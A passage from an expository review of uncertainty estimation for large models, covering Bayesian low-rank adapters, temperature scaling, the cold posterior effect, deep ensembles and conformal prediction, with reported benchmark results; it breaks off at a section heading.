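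Aitchison supports the argument with OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's next-token probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining. The argument is convincing for average behaviour on text like the training text, but less so for rare facts. A fact that appears once gives the model a single noisy update, which can be unbiased without teaching the model how weak the evidence from one appearance is. Average calibration over all text can also hide overconfidence on particular questions, and the argument doesn't cover distribution shift.

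Aitchison accepts that Bayesian methods can still help when training takes several passes, but expects this to matter less as fine-tuning datasets grow too.

### The debate at Dagstuhl

Aitchison also presented this argument at the 2024 Dagstuhl seminar, where participants debated the motion "Bayes is useless if we cannot scale to LLMs". According to Fortuin and colleagues, supporters said that Bayesian methods will stay relevant only if they work for language models. Opponents replied that small datasets, scientific experiments and clinical trials need Bayesian methods regardless. They also suggested using a language model's knowledge as the prior for another statistical model.

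In a related debate, seminar participants disagreed about whether Bayes' theorem is "broken" for large models. Critics said that the theorem is meant for beliefs about real things, which a network's weights are not. Defenders conceded that its benefits may shrink as datasets grow, but said that it still helps when fine-tuning a pretrained model on a small dataset. The participants reached no consensus, though Aitchison, like the defenders, saw fine-tuning as the promising use of Bayesian methods.

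### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes a lot of memory, so developers often train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. They freeze each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and add the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

h = W₀x + BAx

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. In a rank-8 adapter, A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, so together they have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the matrix's total. After training, developers can add BA to W₀, and the model runs as fast as before.

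Fine-tuning can badly damage calibration. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on the small version of WinoGrande, a test of common sense with two possible answers per question. Accuracy rose from 51% to 76%, but the model was far too confident when it was wrong, and its negative log-likelihood rose from 1.66 to 2.61 (lower is better). Giving each answer a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

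A Bayesian adapter has a probability distribution over A and B and leaves W₀ fixed:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W₀, A, B) p(A, B | D) dA dB

This is a hybrid method with uncertain weights in many layers. It still needs approximations because the full covariance matrix of those weights would be too large. One set of adapters for Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, has 4.48 million weights, and the matrix for these would take up about 80 terabytes.

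### Ways to obtain the posterior

Laplace-LoRA, which Aitchison helped to develop, applies the linearised Laplace approximation to a trained adapter and simplifies the curvature matrix with Kronecker products.

BLoB uses variational inference during fine-tuning instead. It learns a mean and a variance for every weight in A, while each weight in B has a single value. Each training step samples one A, and predictions usually average over ten samples.

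Several successors to BLoB need fewer variances. ScalaBL puts r random multipliers between B and A, where r is the rank, so the matrix above needs 8 variances instead of 32,768. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) randomly switches off some of the adapter's r components. TFB needs no extra training. It adds noise to a trained adapter and searches for the largest amount of noise that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a chosen tolerance, so the resulting uncertainty depends partly on that tolerance.

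Averaging predictions over samples of an adapter normally takes a full pass through the model for each sample. Xiang, Li and Lu (2026), in *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, avoid this by using a Bayesian last layer, so only that layer runs again for each sample. They train it together with a modified adapter called PoLAR, which keeps its directions at right angles to each other, because ordinary adapters often use fewer directions than their rank allows. A Bayesian last layer can't represent uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute.

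*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes both A and B uncertain, but generates each from a much smaller random matrix U, which is 9 × 9 in the main experiments. Learned projections expand U to the size of A or B, and the method then adds noise. A normalising flow, a learned invertible function, reshapes the distribution of U so that it need not be Gaussian. The method adds 0.42 million parameters to the adapter's 4.48 million.

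### Accuracy, calibration and cost

Lin and colleagues compared these methods on Llama-2-7B with six sets of questions about common sense, elementary science and reading. The table shows their results averaged over the six sets. They measured times on one task, and the table gives these as multiples of the ordinary adapter's time.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood | Training time | Prediction time |
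| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary adapter | 75.9% | 18.0% | 1.42 | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | 75.7% | 6.4% | 0.60 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 76.1% | 4.8% | 0.57 | 1.12 | 4.4 |
| BLoB | 77.6% | 5.1% | 0.53 | 1.11 | 6.3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 78.0% | 5.0% | 0.56 | 1.23 | 2.8 |

All three Bayesian methods reduce the calibration error from 18% to about 5%. But temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by one number chosen on held-out answers, achieves nearly nine-tenths of that reduction and needs only one pass per prediction. BLoB and Bayesian-LoRA also improve accuracy by about two percentage points, which temperature scaling can't do because it never changes which answer ranks first. BLoB's prediction time is for four samples, but its other results use ten, so its predictions take longer when it achieves those results.

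Lin and colleagues report that Bayesian-LoRA reduces calibration error by up to 84%. That figure comes from the small version of WinoGrande, where the error fell from 30.8% to 4.9%, but Bayesian-LoRA had a worse negative log-likelihood there than temperature scaling, 0.79 against 0.68. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the error fell only from 9.8% to 5.7%, and Laplace-LoRA reached 3.5%. Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which spreads a tenth of the target probability evenly over the possible answers. This lowers confidence by itself, so some of the improvement may not come from the Bayesian method.

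Their results on mathematics problems are better evidence for Bayesian adapters. For a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights, the calibration error for the model's written reasoning was 12.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, 10.7% with temperature scaling, 7.1% with Laplace-LoRA, 8.4% with BLoB and 5.8% with Bayesian-LoRA. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, temperature scaling barely changed the error (9.0% to 8.9%), while Bayesian-LoRA reduced it to 6.3%. BLoB lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on the Qwen2.5 model and 1.4 on the Qwen3 model.

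All the methods were much worse calibrated on unfamiliar subjects. Lin and colleagues trained adapters on OpenBookQA and tested them on questions about computing, engineering, law and health. The average calibration error over these four subjects was 35.5% for the ordinary adapter, 18.2% for temperature scaling, 17.2% for Laplace-LoRA, 19.2% for BLoB and 15.2% for Bayesian-LoRA. Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest error by a small margin, but its error was still nearly three times as large as on familiar questions. A deferral rule that relied on these probabilities would miss many errors.

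### When a Bayesian adapter is worth using

Samplawski and colleagues, some of whom developed ScalaBL, made a broader comparison using Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and TFB at every size. They attribute this to the choice of tests, because current models already answer most of the questions correctly. On ARC-Challenge, another popular set of science questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. When fine-tuning improves accuracy so little, a Bayesian adapter becomes a computationally intensive way to correct the model's confidence.

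The amount of training data mattered more. On the smaller versions of WinoGrande, the Bayesian methods estimated uncertainty better than ordinary adapters, but with more data all the methods gave similar results. This fits Aitchison's argument. Samplawski and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps with four examples each, which is about 31 passes through WinoGrande's small training set of 640 examples but only two through the large one of about 10,000.

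The clearest benefit was in choosing which examples to label. The task was to match a plotted curve to its equation. Each method started with ten labelled examples and repeatedly used its own uncertainty to choose ten more. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA ended up with better log-likelihoods than the ordinary adapter. Labels are scarce in this setting, so holding some out to fit a temperature also leaves noticeably fewer for training.

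When the team added heavy noise to medical scans, the Bayesian methods also became more uncertain about their errors, while ordinary adapters stayed confident. Temperature scaling again did about as well. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who only wants a well-calibrated classifier should probably collect a validation set and use temperature scaling.

They also found that Laplace-LoRA needs far more memory than the other methods when making predictions, and that the gap grows with model size. Lin and colleagues report that it needs almost no extra memory, but they measured memory during training.

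### Sampling part of Llama 3

Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, sampled some of Llama 3's own weights instead of using adapters. They sampled 218 million of its 8 billion weights, all in the last attention layer. They fine-tuned ten copies of that layer on science textbooks with stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and used the last sample from each. They then gave the model 100 scientific statements with the last word missing, first in English and then in Samoan, a language the textbooks did not contain.

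| Model | Uncertainty measure | AUROC for detecting Samoan | Loss on English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 before fine-tuning | Total | 0.62 | 4.68 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Total | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| Ten sampled copies | Total | 0.90 | 4.40 |
| Ten sampled copies | Epistemic | 0.95 | 4.40 |

Disagreement between the copies separated the languages better than total uncertainty did. This makes sense because a sentence can have many reasonable endings, which raises total uncertainty even on familiar text. But predictions in English got worse. The loss rose from 4.20 to 4.40, which means the probability typically given to the correct word fell from about 1.5% to about 1.2%.

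Sommer and Rügamer cite this result as evidence that sampling works at scale. It is weak evidence for sampling itself, because the main comparison has no ensemble of ten ordinarily trained copies. A single sampling chain did not improve detection, so most of the benefit may come from the ten separate starts. Duffield and colleagues note that with a lot of data the added noise becomes very small, and that ordinary ensembles then come close to their method. Samoan is also an easy case, since a simple language detector could recognise it, whereas a user would usually want to know which fluent English answers are wrong.

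They also tested updating, which the Dagstuhl participants had considered the unique benefit of Bayesian methods. They trained an adapter for Llama 2 on one book after another. With ordinary training, the model's predictions on earlier books soon got worse. When they used a Laplace approximation of each posterior as the prior for the next book, the model kept most of what it had learned. This result is more distinctive than the calibration gains, because temperature scaling can't prevent forgetting.

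### Ensembles of specialists

Bayesian averaging assumes that a single weight setting is right, but fine-tuning data often violate this assumption. For example, some raters may prefer that a chatbot refuse an ambiguous medical question, while others prefer that it answer. With enough of these examples, the posterior concentrates on one compromise, and the uncertainty estimates no longer reflect the disagreement.

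Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, propose an ensemble of adapters that can preserve the disagreement. For a distribution Q over adapters θ, the loss on one example is

ℓ_α = −(1/α) log E_Q[p(y | x, θ)^α]

The loss is based on Rényi's generalisation of entropy. As α approaches 0, it becomes the average of the adapters' separate losses, as in variational inference. At α = 1, it is the loss of their averaged prediction, so an adapter can be useful even if it predicts only some of the examples well.

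Cordero-Encinar and colleagues illustrate the difference with two examples and three models. A generalist gives each correct answer a probability of 0.3. One specialist gives the first correct answer 0.9 and the second 0.01, and the other does the reverse. Ordinary Bayesian inference multiplies the probabilities, so it gives more weight to the generalist (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) than to either specialist (0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009). But an equal mixture of the specialists gives each correct answer 0.455, which is better than the generalist's 0.3. Their method favours the specialists when α is above about 0.56.

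During training, each example mostly updates the adapters that already fit it well. Adapter i's share of the update is proportional to exp(αsᵢ), where sᵢ is the log-likelihood it assigns to the whole answer. In long answers, small differences per token can add up to a large difference in share. If one of two adapters has a log-likelihood 0.05 higher per token over 100 tokens, it gets 99% of the update at α = 1, but 62% at α = 0.1.

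Cordero-Encinar and colleagues call the disagreement between specialists epistemic uncertainty. The label is doubtful, because more ratings from the same divided group of raters would not remove the disagreement. The disagreement could still be useful for deferral, since questions on which people's preferences conflict are good ones to pass to a human. The method also needs more computation as the number of adapters grows, because each adapter has to process every example.

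### Doubt about fine-tuning and hallucination

An adapter's posterior is conditional on the pretrained weights W₀, which are the same in every sample. The spread of the samples therefore measures the uncertainty that remains given the fine-tuning examples, not how well the pretraining text supports a fact.

Suppose many web pages give the wrong date for a treaty, and a law firm fine-tunes a model on 500 questions about contracts. The 500 examples contain no information about the treaty, so ten samples of the adapter will probably all repeat the wrong date. If they disagree, it may only be because small random changes to the adapter alter the answer. That could happen more often with facts the model has barely learned, but Bayes' theorem doesn't guarantee it.

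An adapter posterior covers changes in only a few directions around one fixed starting point, and the only data behind it are the fine-tuning examples. Samplawski and colleagues write that it captures uncertainty "in the full weight space", which is true in the sense that the adapter's update BA can change every entry of the frozen matrices.

This narrows the 2024 position paper's suggestion that Bayesian methods could help with hallucinations. A Bayesian adapter is well suited to helping a hospital with a few hundred labelled scans tell when the model has learned too little from them. But it is a poor tool for catching invented citations, or the wrong name for sulfuric acid that two chatbots accepted, if those errors come from pretraining. Covering them would require a posterior over the pretrained weights, which takes too much compute to approximate well for a large model.

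### Other signs that an answer is wrong

If pretraining leaves a model well calibrated, its probabilities already reflect much of its uncertainty about facts. The evidence for good calibration is better for pretrained models than for fine-tuned ones. Samplawski and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models were better calibrated even with ordinary adapters, but Lin and colleagues measured a calibration error of 9% for a fine-tuned model with 30 billion weights. The leading commercial models are harder to check because users often can't see their full token probabilities.

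*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) describes several ways to detect uncertainty in a model's output. One is token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. If the next word in a sentence about a central bank could be "raise" with probability 0.6, "cut" with 0.3 or "hold" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.90 nats. But token entropy is also high when the model is choosing between synonyms.

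Semantic entropy avoids this by sampling several answers and grouping those with the same meaning. If four of five answers say a company's profit rose and one says it fell, the entropy is 0.50 nats. If all five agree, it is zero. The method needs several answers per question, but no Bayesian training or access to the weights.

Both measures miss an error that the model repeats with confidence, and so does a Bayesian adapter when all its samples share the error. Pesaranghader and Li recommend using calibration error to find such cases. Calibration error can show that a model is overconfident in general, but it can't identify a particular wrong answer because it is an average over questions with known answers. They also write that estimates from Bayesian networks can be used without checking calibration. Laplace-LoRA's calibration error of 23.9% on law questions contradicts this.

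Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. Pesaranghader and Li report that models can often predict better than chance whether their answers are correct. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, cite evidence that separate circuits produce a model's stated confidence, largely independently of whether the answer is true. These findings are compatible, because a model's confidence can predict correctness better than chance but still too weakly for a deferral rule.

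Ren and colleagues try to correct overconfidence by switching off some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They use fewer than 50 examples to find heads that contribute to confident errors, then disable the most influential ones, typically six to eight. In tests of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on five sets of multiple-choice questions, this improved calibration error, log-likelihood and the Brier score without reducing accuracy. The method needs no retraining and only one pass per prediction, which makes it another competitor to Bayesian adapters.

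Samplawski and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence and the agreement between its repeated answers are often effective, but object that neither can measure uncertainty about the model's weights. Their benchmark includes neither method, so it can't show whether sampling an adapter ten times catches more errors than sampling ten answers from the same model.

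## The case for calibrating predictions without Bayesian inference

Temperature scaling gave fine-tuned language models most of the calibration benefit of Bayesian adapters, with only one pass through the model per prediction. Such results support the view that uncertainty estimates are good if they match outcomes on held-out data, however they are produced. Developers would train one or a few ordinary networks and correct their outputs using data set aside for that purpose. Fortuin and colleagues report that critics at the Dagstuhl seminar thought point estimates and conformal prediction were often more practical for large models. Defenders replied that the failures of Bayesian inference come from how people implement it, not from Bayes' theorem.

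### A posterior as a weighting of models

Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position: There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, make the conceptual case. They start from a known result, that Bayes' theorem solves an optimisation problem. Among all probability distributions q over models, the posterior is the one that minimises

E_q[−log p(D | θ)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is smaller when the models fit the data, and the second is smaller when q stays close to the prior. Variational inference minimises the same quantity over a restricted family of distributions. Without the second term, the problem becomes ordinary training.

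Melev and Kauermann point out that this problem doesn't involve how often predictions turn out right. They conclude that a posterior is a weighting of models and not a measure of uncertainty. Suppose 90% of a posterior predictive distribution for a patient's blood pressure lies between 120 and 140. On their reading, this describes the outputs of a weighted collection of models and doesn't imply a 90% chance that the patient's blood pressure is in that range.

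The optimisation alone doesn't prove this, because the same posterior follows from the rules of probability, and its predictions match long-run frequencies if the prior and likelihood are correct. A better argument is that these conditions fail for neural networks. With a fixed number of parameters and ever more data, the prior stops mattering and a 90% interval contains the true parameter about 90% of the time (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). Modern networks often have more weights than training examples, so the prior still matters, and there is little guidance on how to choose it.

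Melev and Kauermann propose judging a prior by coverage, the share of new outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. This could be measured as the average coverage over many possible training sets, the worst coverage for any training set, or the share of training sets for which coverage reaches the target. All three depend on the true distribution of the data, which nobody knows. But a user can correct a single posterior by widening its intervals until they contain 90% of the outcomes in a held-out set.

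One test of this correction used a linear model with 20 parameters, 30 training examples and 30 held-out examples. The true parameters came from a distribution centred on 0, but the centre of the prior ranged from −10 to 10. With the worst priors, the uncorrected 90% intervals contained only about half of new outcomes, and they were no wider than with good priors. The corrected intervals reached 90% coverage when the prior's centre was between −5 and 5. Outside that range, the correction needed quantiles too extreme for the computer to calculate. When the model also lacked an important variable, neither kind of interval reached 90% coverage.

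The uncorrected intervals also fell short of 90% coverage when the prior was centred on 0. The model is nearly right in that case, so exact Bayesian intervals should cover slightly more than 90%, and numerical error may explain the shortfall. The simulation is good evidence that a badly wrong prior can greatly reduce coverage and that held-out data can often restore it, but it included no neural networks.

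### Priors over weights and priors over functions

In a blog post, Gelada and Buckman criticize the prior. Large networks can fit training images even when the labels are random. So among the weight settings that fit any given training set perfectly, some classify new images well and others badly. The likelihood is the same for both. If the prior also gives them similar probabilities, so does the posterior, however large the training set is. Gelada and Buckman call such a prior "generalization-agnostic".

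Suppose ten images each belong to class A or class B. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label them, and a modeller gives each the same prior probability. Once nine labels are known, two possibilities remain, each with a probability of one half, so the nine labels provide no information about the tenth. A prior that favours giving similar images the same label would do better, but the modeller has to supply that preference.

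Gelada and Buckman suspect that the usual Gaussian priors over weights have this fault. A Gaussian gives nearby weight settings similar probabilities, and training moves the weights only slightly from their starting point whether the labels are real or random. They call this part of their argument speculative. They accept that Bayesian networks often give reasonable uncertainty estimates in practice, but suggest this may be because the approximations are far from the true posterior.

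Wilson replied to an earlier version of the argument, which Gelada had made on Twitter. Wilson argued that the important prior is the one over functions. A vague prior over weights doesn't produce a vague prior over functions, because the network's design also shapes the function. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, so its function has some structure even when its weights are random. The network's ability to fit random labels shows that the prior gives some probability to functions that fit them, but not that it gives them as much as sensible functions. A Gaussian process can also fit pure noise, yet its prior gives much more probability to smoother functions.

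This is a good answer to the claim that a vague prior over weights must be useless. It doesn't show that the prior over functions is accurate enough for calibrated predictions, and one direct check was discouraging. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel, Roth and colleagues drew random weights from a standard Gaussian prior for a 20-layer image classifier and ran the networks on CIFAR-10. Each network assigned nearly all the images to the same few classes, a pattern nobody would expect before seeing any labels.

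Wilson also argues that relying on one weight setting is a stronger assumption than using an imperfect prior. This is a fair objection to using a network's raw confidence, but a weaker objection to correcting that confidence on held-out data.

### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel and colleagues became better known for a different result. They sampled from altered posteriors of the form

p_T(θ | D) ∝ [p(D | θ) p(θ)]^(1/T)

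The temperature T is 1 for the ordinary posterior and lower for a "cold" one. Setting T to 0.1 has the same effect as counting every training example ten times and sharpening the prior to match.

At T = 1, the ordinary posterior, both the 20-layer image classifier and a network that classified film reviews predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Temperatures below 0.1 greatly improved the image classifier's accuracy and log-likelihood, and lowering the temperature also improved its Brier score and calibration error. Even at T = 0.0001, which amounts to counting each image 10,000 times, the image classifier did better than it did at T = 1 and better than the single network. The film-review network did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

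Many researchers had blamed the weak results of Bayesian networks on poor approximations to the posterior. If the true posterior predicts worse than ordinary training, better approximations won't help. Wenzel and colleagues also found that much of the earlier evidence for Bayesian deep learning came from cold posteriors. In at least two papers, the cooling was an accident in the code. They knew of no published work in which a Bayesian deep network did well without cooling (T = 1), and of no publicised industrial use of one as of early 2020.

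### What causes it

Wenzel and colleagues looked for the cause in the likelihood, the prior and the computation, where Knoblauch's three assumptions can fail. They thought the computation was sound because their sampler agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small networks. They suspected the prior, but changing its variance from 0.001 to 10 did not remove the effect. Their test of the likelihood was inconclusive.

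Izmailov and colleagues, using much more accurate sampling, concluded in 2021 that the effect was largely an artefact of data augmentation. This is the practice of training on randomly flipped, shifted or cropped copies of each image. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, worked out why it matters. If each image has K altered copies, stochastic-gradient sampling ends up with the likelihood

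∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ p(yᵢ | copy j of image i, θ)^(1/K)

Each of the K copies of an image counts as 1/K of an observation. If K were 10 and the network's predictions for the copies were unrelated, the original image would count as only a tenth of an observation, which a temperature of 0.1 would correct. If the copies were identical, they would add up to one full observation and need no correction. Real copies are somewhere in between, so the right temperature isn't obvious.

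Augmentation can't fully explain the benefit of cold posteriors. The film-review network in the 2020 study used no augmentation and still did better with a cold posterior, while Izmailov and colleagues found no such benefit on film reviews. The two studies must differ in some other way, perhaps in how accurately they sampled the posterior.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the standard likelihood implies too much doubt about the labels. Suppose that, before seeing an image's label, every possible set of probabilities for 100 classes is equally plausible. After seeing one label, the expected probability of that class is only 2/101, or about 2%. With a likelihood temperature of 0.01, it is 50.5%. Nearly all labels in standard image collections are correct, so the lower temperature better matches what researchers believe. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith,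 2020) makes the same point, noting that relabelling a training image would provide little new information.

Kapoor and colleagues then built this belief into the model. An 18-layer network using the standard likelihood and data augmentation did best on CIFAR-10 at a temperature of T = 0.001. When they replaced that likelihood with one that favors confident predictions on training images, the network did about as well at T = 1 as at lower temperatures.

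The way people collect data may also contribute. In *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020), Aitchison assumes that an image enters a dataset only if several people independently give it the same label. With three labellers, the probability that all of them choose a label is the cube of the probability that a single labeller does, so the likelihood should also be cubed, which is the same as using a temperature of one third. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), Noci, Roth and colleagues object that real datasets often tolerate some disagreement.

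A more recent explanation applies even when the model is correct. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) studied linear regression with a correct prior and likelihood in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. They proved that, although people usually describe an approximation with independent Gaussian weights as overconfident, its predictions are on average too uncertain for inputs like the training data.

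The earlier example of two correlated weights shows how both can be true. The approximate variance was 1.9 times the exact one for the weights' difference and 0.1 times the exact one for their sum, and these ratios average 1. Odgers and colleagues prove that this average, taken over the posterior's principal directions, is always 1. The exact posterior is narrowest in the directions where the training data vary most, because the data constrain the weights most in those directions, and the approximation is too wide there.

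In the example, a temperature of about 0.53 would correct the variance of the difference but reduce the variance of the sum from 0.38 to 0.2, further from the correct value of 3.8. Consistent with this, Odgers and colleagues found that a warm posterior, with a temperature above 1, works better on unfamiliar data. This is a problem for safety uses because choosing the temperature on familiar held-out data may make the model more overconfident on unfamiliar cases.

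*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven approximate inference methods, four kinds of prior and temperatures from 1 to 10⁻⁷ on three image datasets, without data augmentation. The choice of prior made little difference. The cold posterior effect was strong for variational inference, including IVON, varied for the Laplace approximation and was weak for methods based on ensembles. Variational inference gave the worst results even at its best temperature. Tuning was limited and aimed at accuracy, so better tuning for calibration might change the ranking.

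These explanations make the effect much weaker evidence against Bayesian inference than it seemed in 2020, but they don't show that Bayes' theorem alone produces calibrated predictions. Cheng and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the approximate method first, then tune the temperature on validation data, before spending much effort on simple priors. Advocates of calibration without Bayesian inference give similar advice for ordinary networks.

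### Temperature scaling

A classifier computes a score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling adjusts that last step:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on held-out examples with known labels and record the scores.
3. Find the temperature T that gives these labels the highest log-likelihood when the probability of class k is exp(z_k/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).
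4. Divide the scores by the same T for every future prediction.

For scores of 4, 2 and 0, an unscaled network gives probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities to 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. This temperature applies to the network's outputs, not to a distribution over weights. Ordinary networks usually need a temperature above 1, which lowers confidence, because their confidence tends to exceed their accuracy.

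Temperature scaling fits only one number, so a modest held-out set is enough. But with two classes, it never changes how images rank by confidence, so a hospital that always sends the 20% least certain scans to a doctor would send the same scans before and after scaling. Scaling does help when the rule depends on the probabilities themselves, such as sending the doctor every scan with more than a 5% chance of error. Bayesian averaging over weights can also change the ranking, so in principle it can improve both kinds of rule.

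### Deep ensembles and the dispute over their name

To build a deep ensemble, a developer trains the same network several times, usually five or ten, from different random starting weights. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the members' probabilities, and their disagreement serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The method needs no special software and no prior beyond the usual penalty on large weights, but it multiplies the computation for training and prediction by the number of members.

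Both sides count deep ensembles among their own methods. Wilson regards them as approximate Bayesian averaging, because a good approximation of the Bayesian integral needs varied weight settings that fit the data well, but these don't have to be true samples from the posterior. Ensemble members usually end up near different peaks of the posterior, whereas many explicitly Bayesian methods explore only one.

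Gelada and Buckman object that people too readily call anything Bayesian if it has a distribution over outputs. They treat ensembles as a simpler alternative that consistently outperforms Bayesian networks. Later papers disagree on whether ensembles are Bayesian. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) lists deep ensembles as non-Bayesian, while *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes them as a way to approximate Bayesian inference.

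An ensemble's spread depends on how many separate solutions training can find, and it need not match the posterior. In linear regression with more examples than parameters, for instance, training normally reaches the same best solution from every starting point. The ensemble's members are then identical, even if there is little data and the posterior is wide.

Repulsive ensembles are a way to close this gap. They train all the members together and add a force that pushes members apart:

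θᵢ ← θᵢ + η [∇ log p(θᵢ | D) − ∇ log ρ(θᵢ)]

η is the step size and ρ is the current density of members around θᵢ. The first gradient moves each member towards higher posterior probability, as ordinary training does, and the second moves it away from crowded regions. In the linear example, the members would spread out around the best solution instead of converging on it. With enough members and an accurate estimate of ρ, their distribution approaches the posterior. Some versions push the members' predictions apart instead of their weights, because very different weights can give the same predictions.

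Repulsive ensembles were among the best methods in the tests by Cheng and colleagues, who recommend them for scalable Bayesian inference. But the comparison did not include ordinary deep ensembles, whose networks are trained independently, so we can't tell from it whether the repulsion was responsible for the results. If ordinary ensembles do as well, users have little reason to compute anything closer to the posterior.

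### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives up on finding the right probability for each case and guarantees only average coverage. The split version, for a target error rate of 10%, works as follows:

1. Train any model on one part of the data.
2. Choose a score that is high when the model does badly, such as one minus the probability it gives to the correct label.
3. Compute this score for 99 held-out examples.
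4. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
5. For a new case, include every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.85. The set then includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. If a model gives a patient's three possible diagnoses probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the set contains the first two.

Using the 90th score as the threshold gives the set a 90% probability of containing the correct label, provided that the 99 held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable. The score of the new case's correct label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 90 of those places it is no higher than the threshold. For n held-out scores and an error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With eight scores and a 10% error rate, the formula gives the ninth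 position. There is no ninth score, so the set has to include every label.

Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee holds even if the model is completely wrong. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) describes exchangeable scores as the only requirement. Bayesian inference has no equivalent guarantee for a misspecified model.

However, the guarantee covers only the average across all patients, not each group of patients. Suppose 80% of a clinic's patients have common conditions and their prediction sets contain the right diagnosis 97.5% of the time, while the other 20% have rare conditions and their sets contain it 60% of the time. Overall coverage is 90%. If patients with rare conditions later make up 60% of arrivals, coverage drops to 75%. The guarantee no longer applies, because the new patients aren't exchangeable with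 the held-out ones.

The 90% is also an average over possible held-out sets. With 99 scores, the true coverage of a particular threshold typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. More held-out data reduces this variation.

A coverage guarantee doesn't make a model useful, either. The model from the first section that gave every patient a 30% chance of retinal disease would produce the set "healthy or diseased" for everyone, which is always right but never helps a doctor. A better model with the same guarantee produces smaller sets, so set size is the natural way to compare models.

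Conformal prediction can't fully replace a probability in the deferral rule. To decide whether a $5 review is worth paying for to avoid a possible $100 error, a hospital needs the chance that a particular patient's diagnosis is wrong. It could use conformal prediction to send every patient whose prediction set contains more than one diagnosis for review. But 90% coverage over all patients doesn't determine the error rate among patients whose set contains a single diagnosis, or the chance of error for any one of them.

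### Conformal calibration of Bayesian predictions

The Bayesian and conformal approaches can work together, as the 2024 position paper suggested they might. A Bayesian model supplies the scores, and held-out data determine the threshold. The posterior can make the prediction sets narrow for easy cases and wide for hard ones, while the conformal step keeps the average coverage on target even if the prior is wrong.

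*The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains why the extra step may be necessary. A 90% Bayesian interval contains 90% of the model's predictive distribution, given the data already seen, whereas a 90% conformal interval contains 90% of real outcomes in the long run. The two intervals agree when the Bayesian model is right but can differ otherwise.

*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) found, in tests on ten benchmark functions, that the 90% intervals of Bayesian neural networks sampled by MCMC were systematically too narrow. A hybrid method that randomly reweights the training data, instead of using a posterior over network weights, had coverage close to 90% and better log scores. The hybrid also had a tuning step that the Bayesian networks lacked, which may explain part of its advantage.

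*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection* (Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues, 2026) shows that a Bayesian model can make conformal prediction sets smaller. When a model predicts that a value is near 0 or near 10, but not in between, standard conformal methods often give one continuous range that includes the middle. The paper's method keeps the regions where the predictive distribution is highest, so it can return two short ranges. In an experiment of this kind, the average size of the set fell from 4.82 to 2.07 while coverage stayed on target. The paper also aims for a stronger guarantee, that coverage is adequate with high probability for the user's particular held-out set, which is like the third of Melev and Kauermann's measures.

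*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025) derives two popular distribution-free methods as special cases of a Bayesian approach. This approach represents uncertainty about the model's future losses rather than its weights, so users don't have to choose a prior over millions of weights. They can also include what they know about how conditions will differ after deployment.

### Whether scale removes the need

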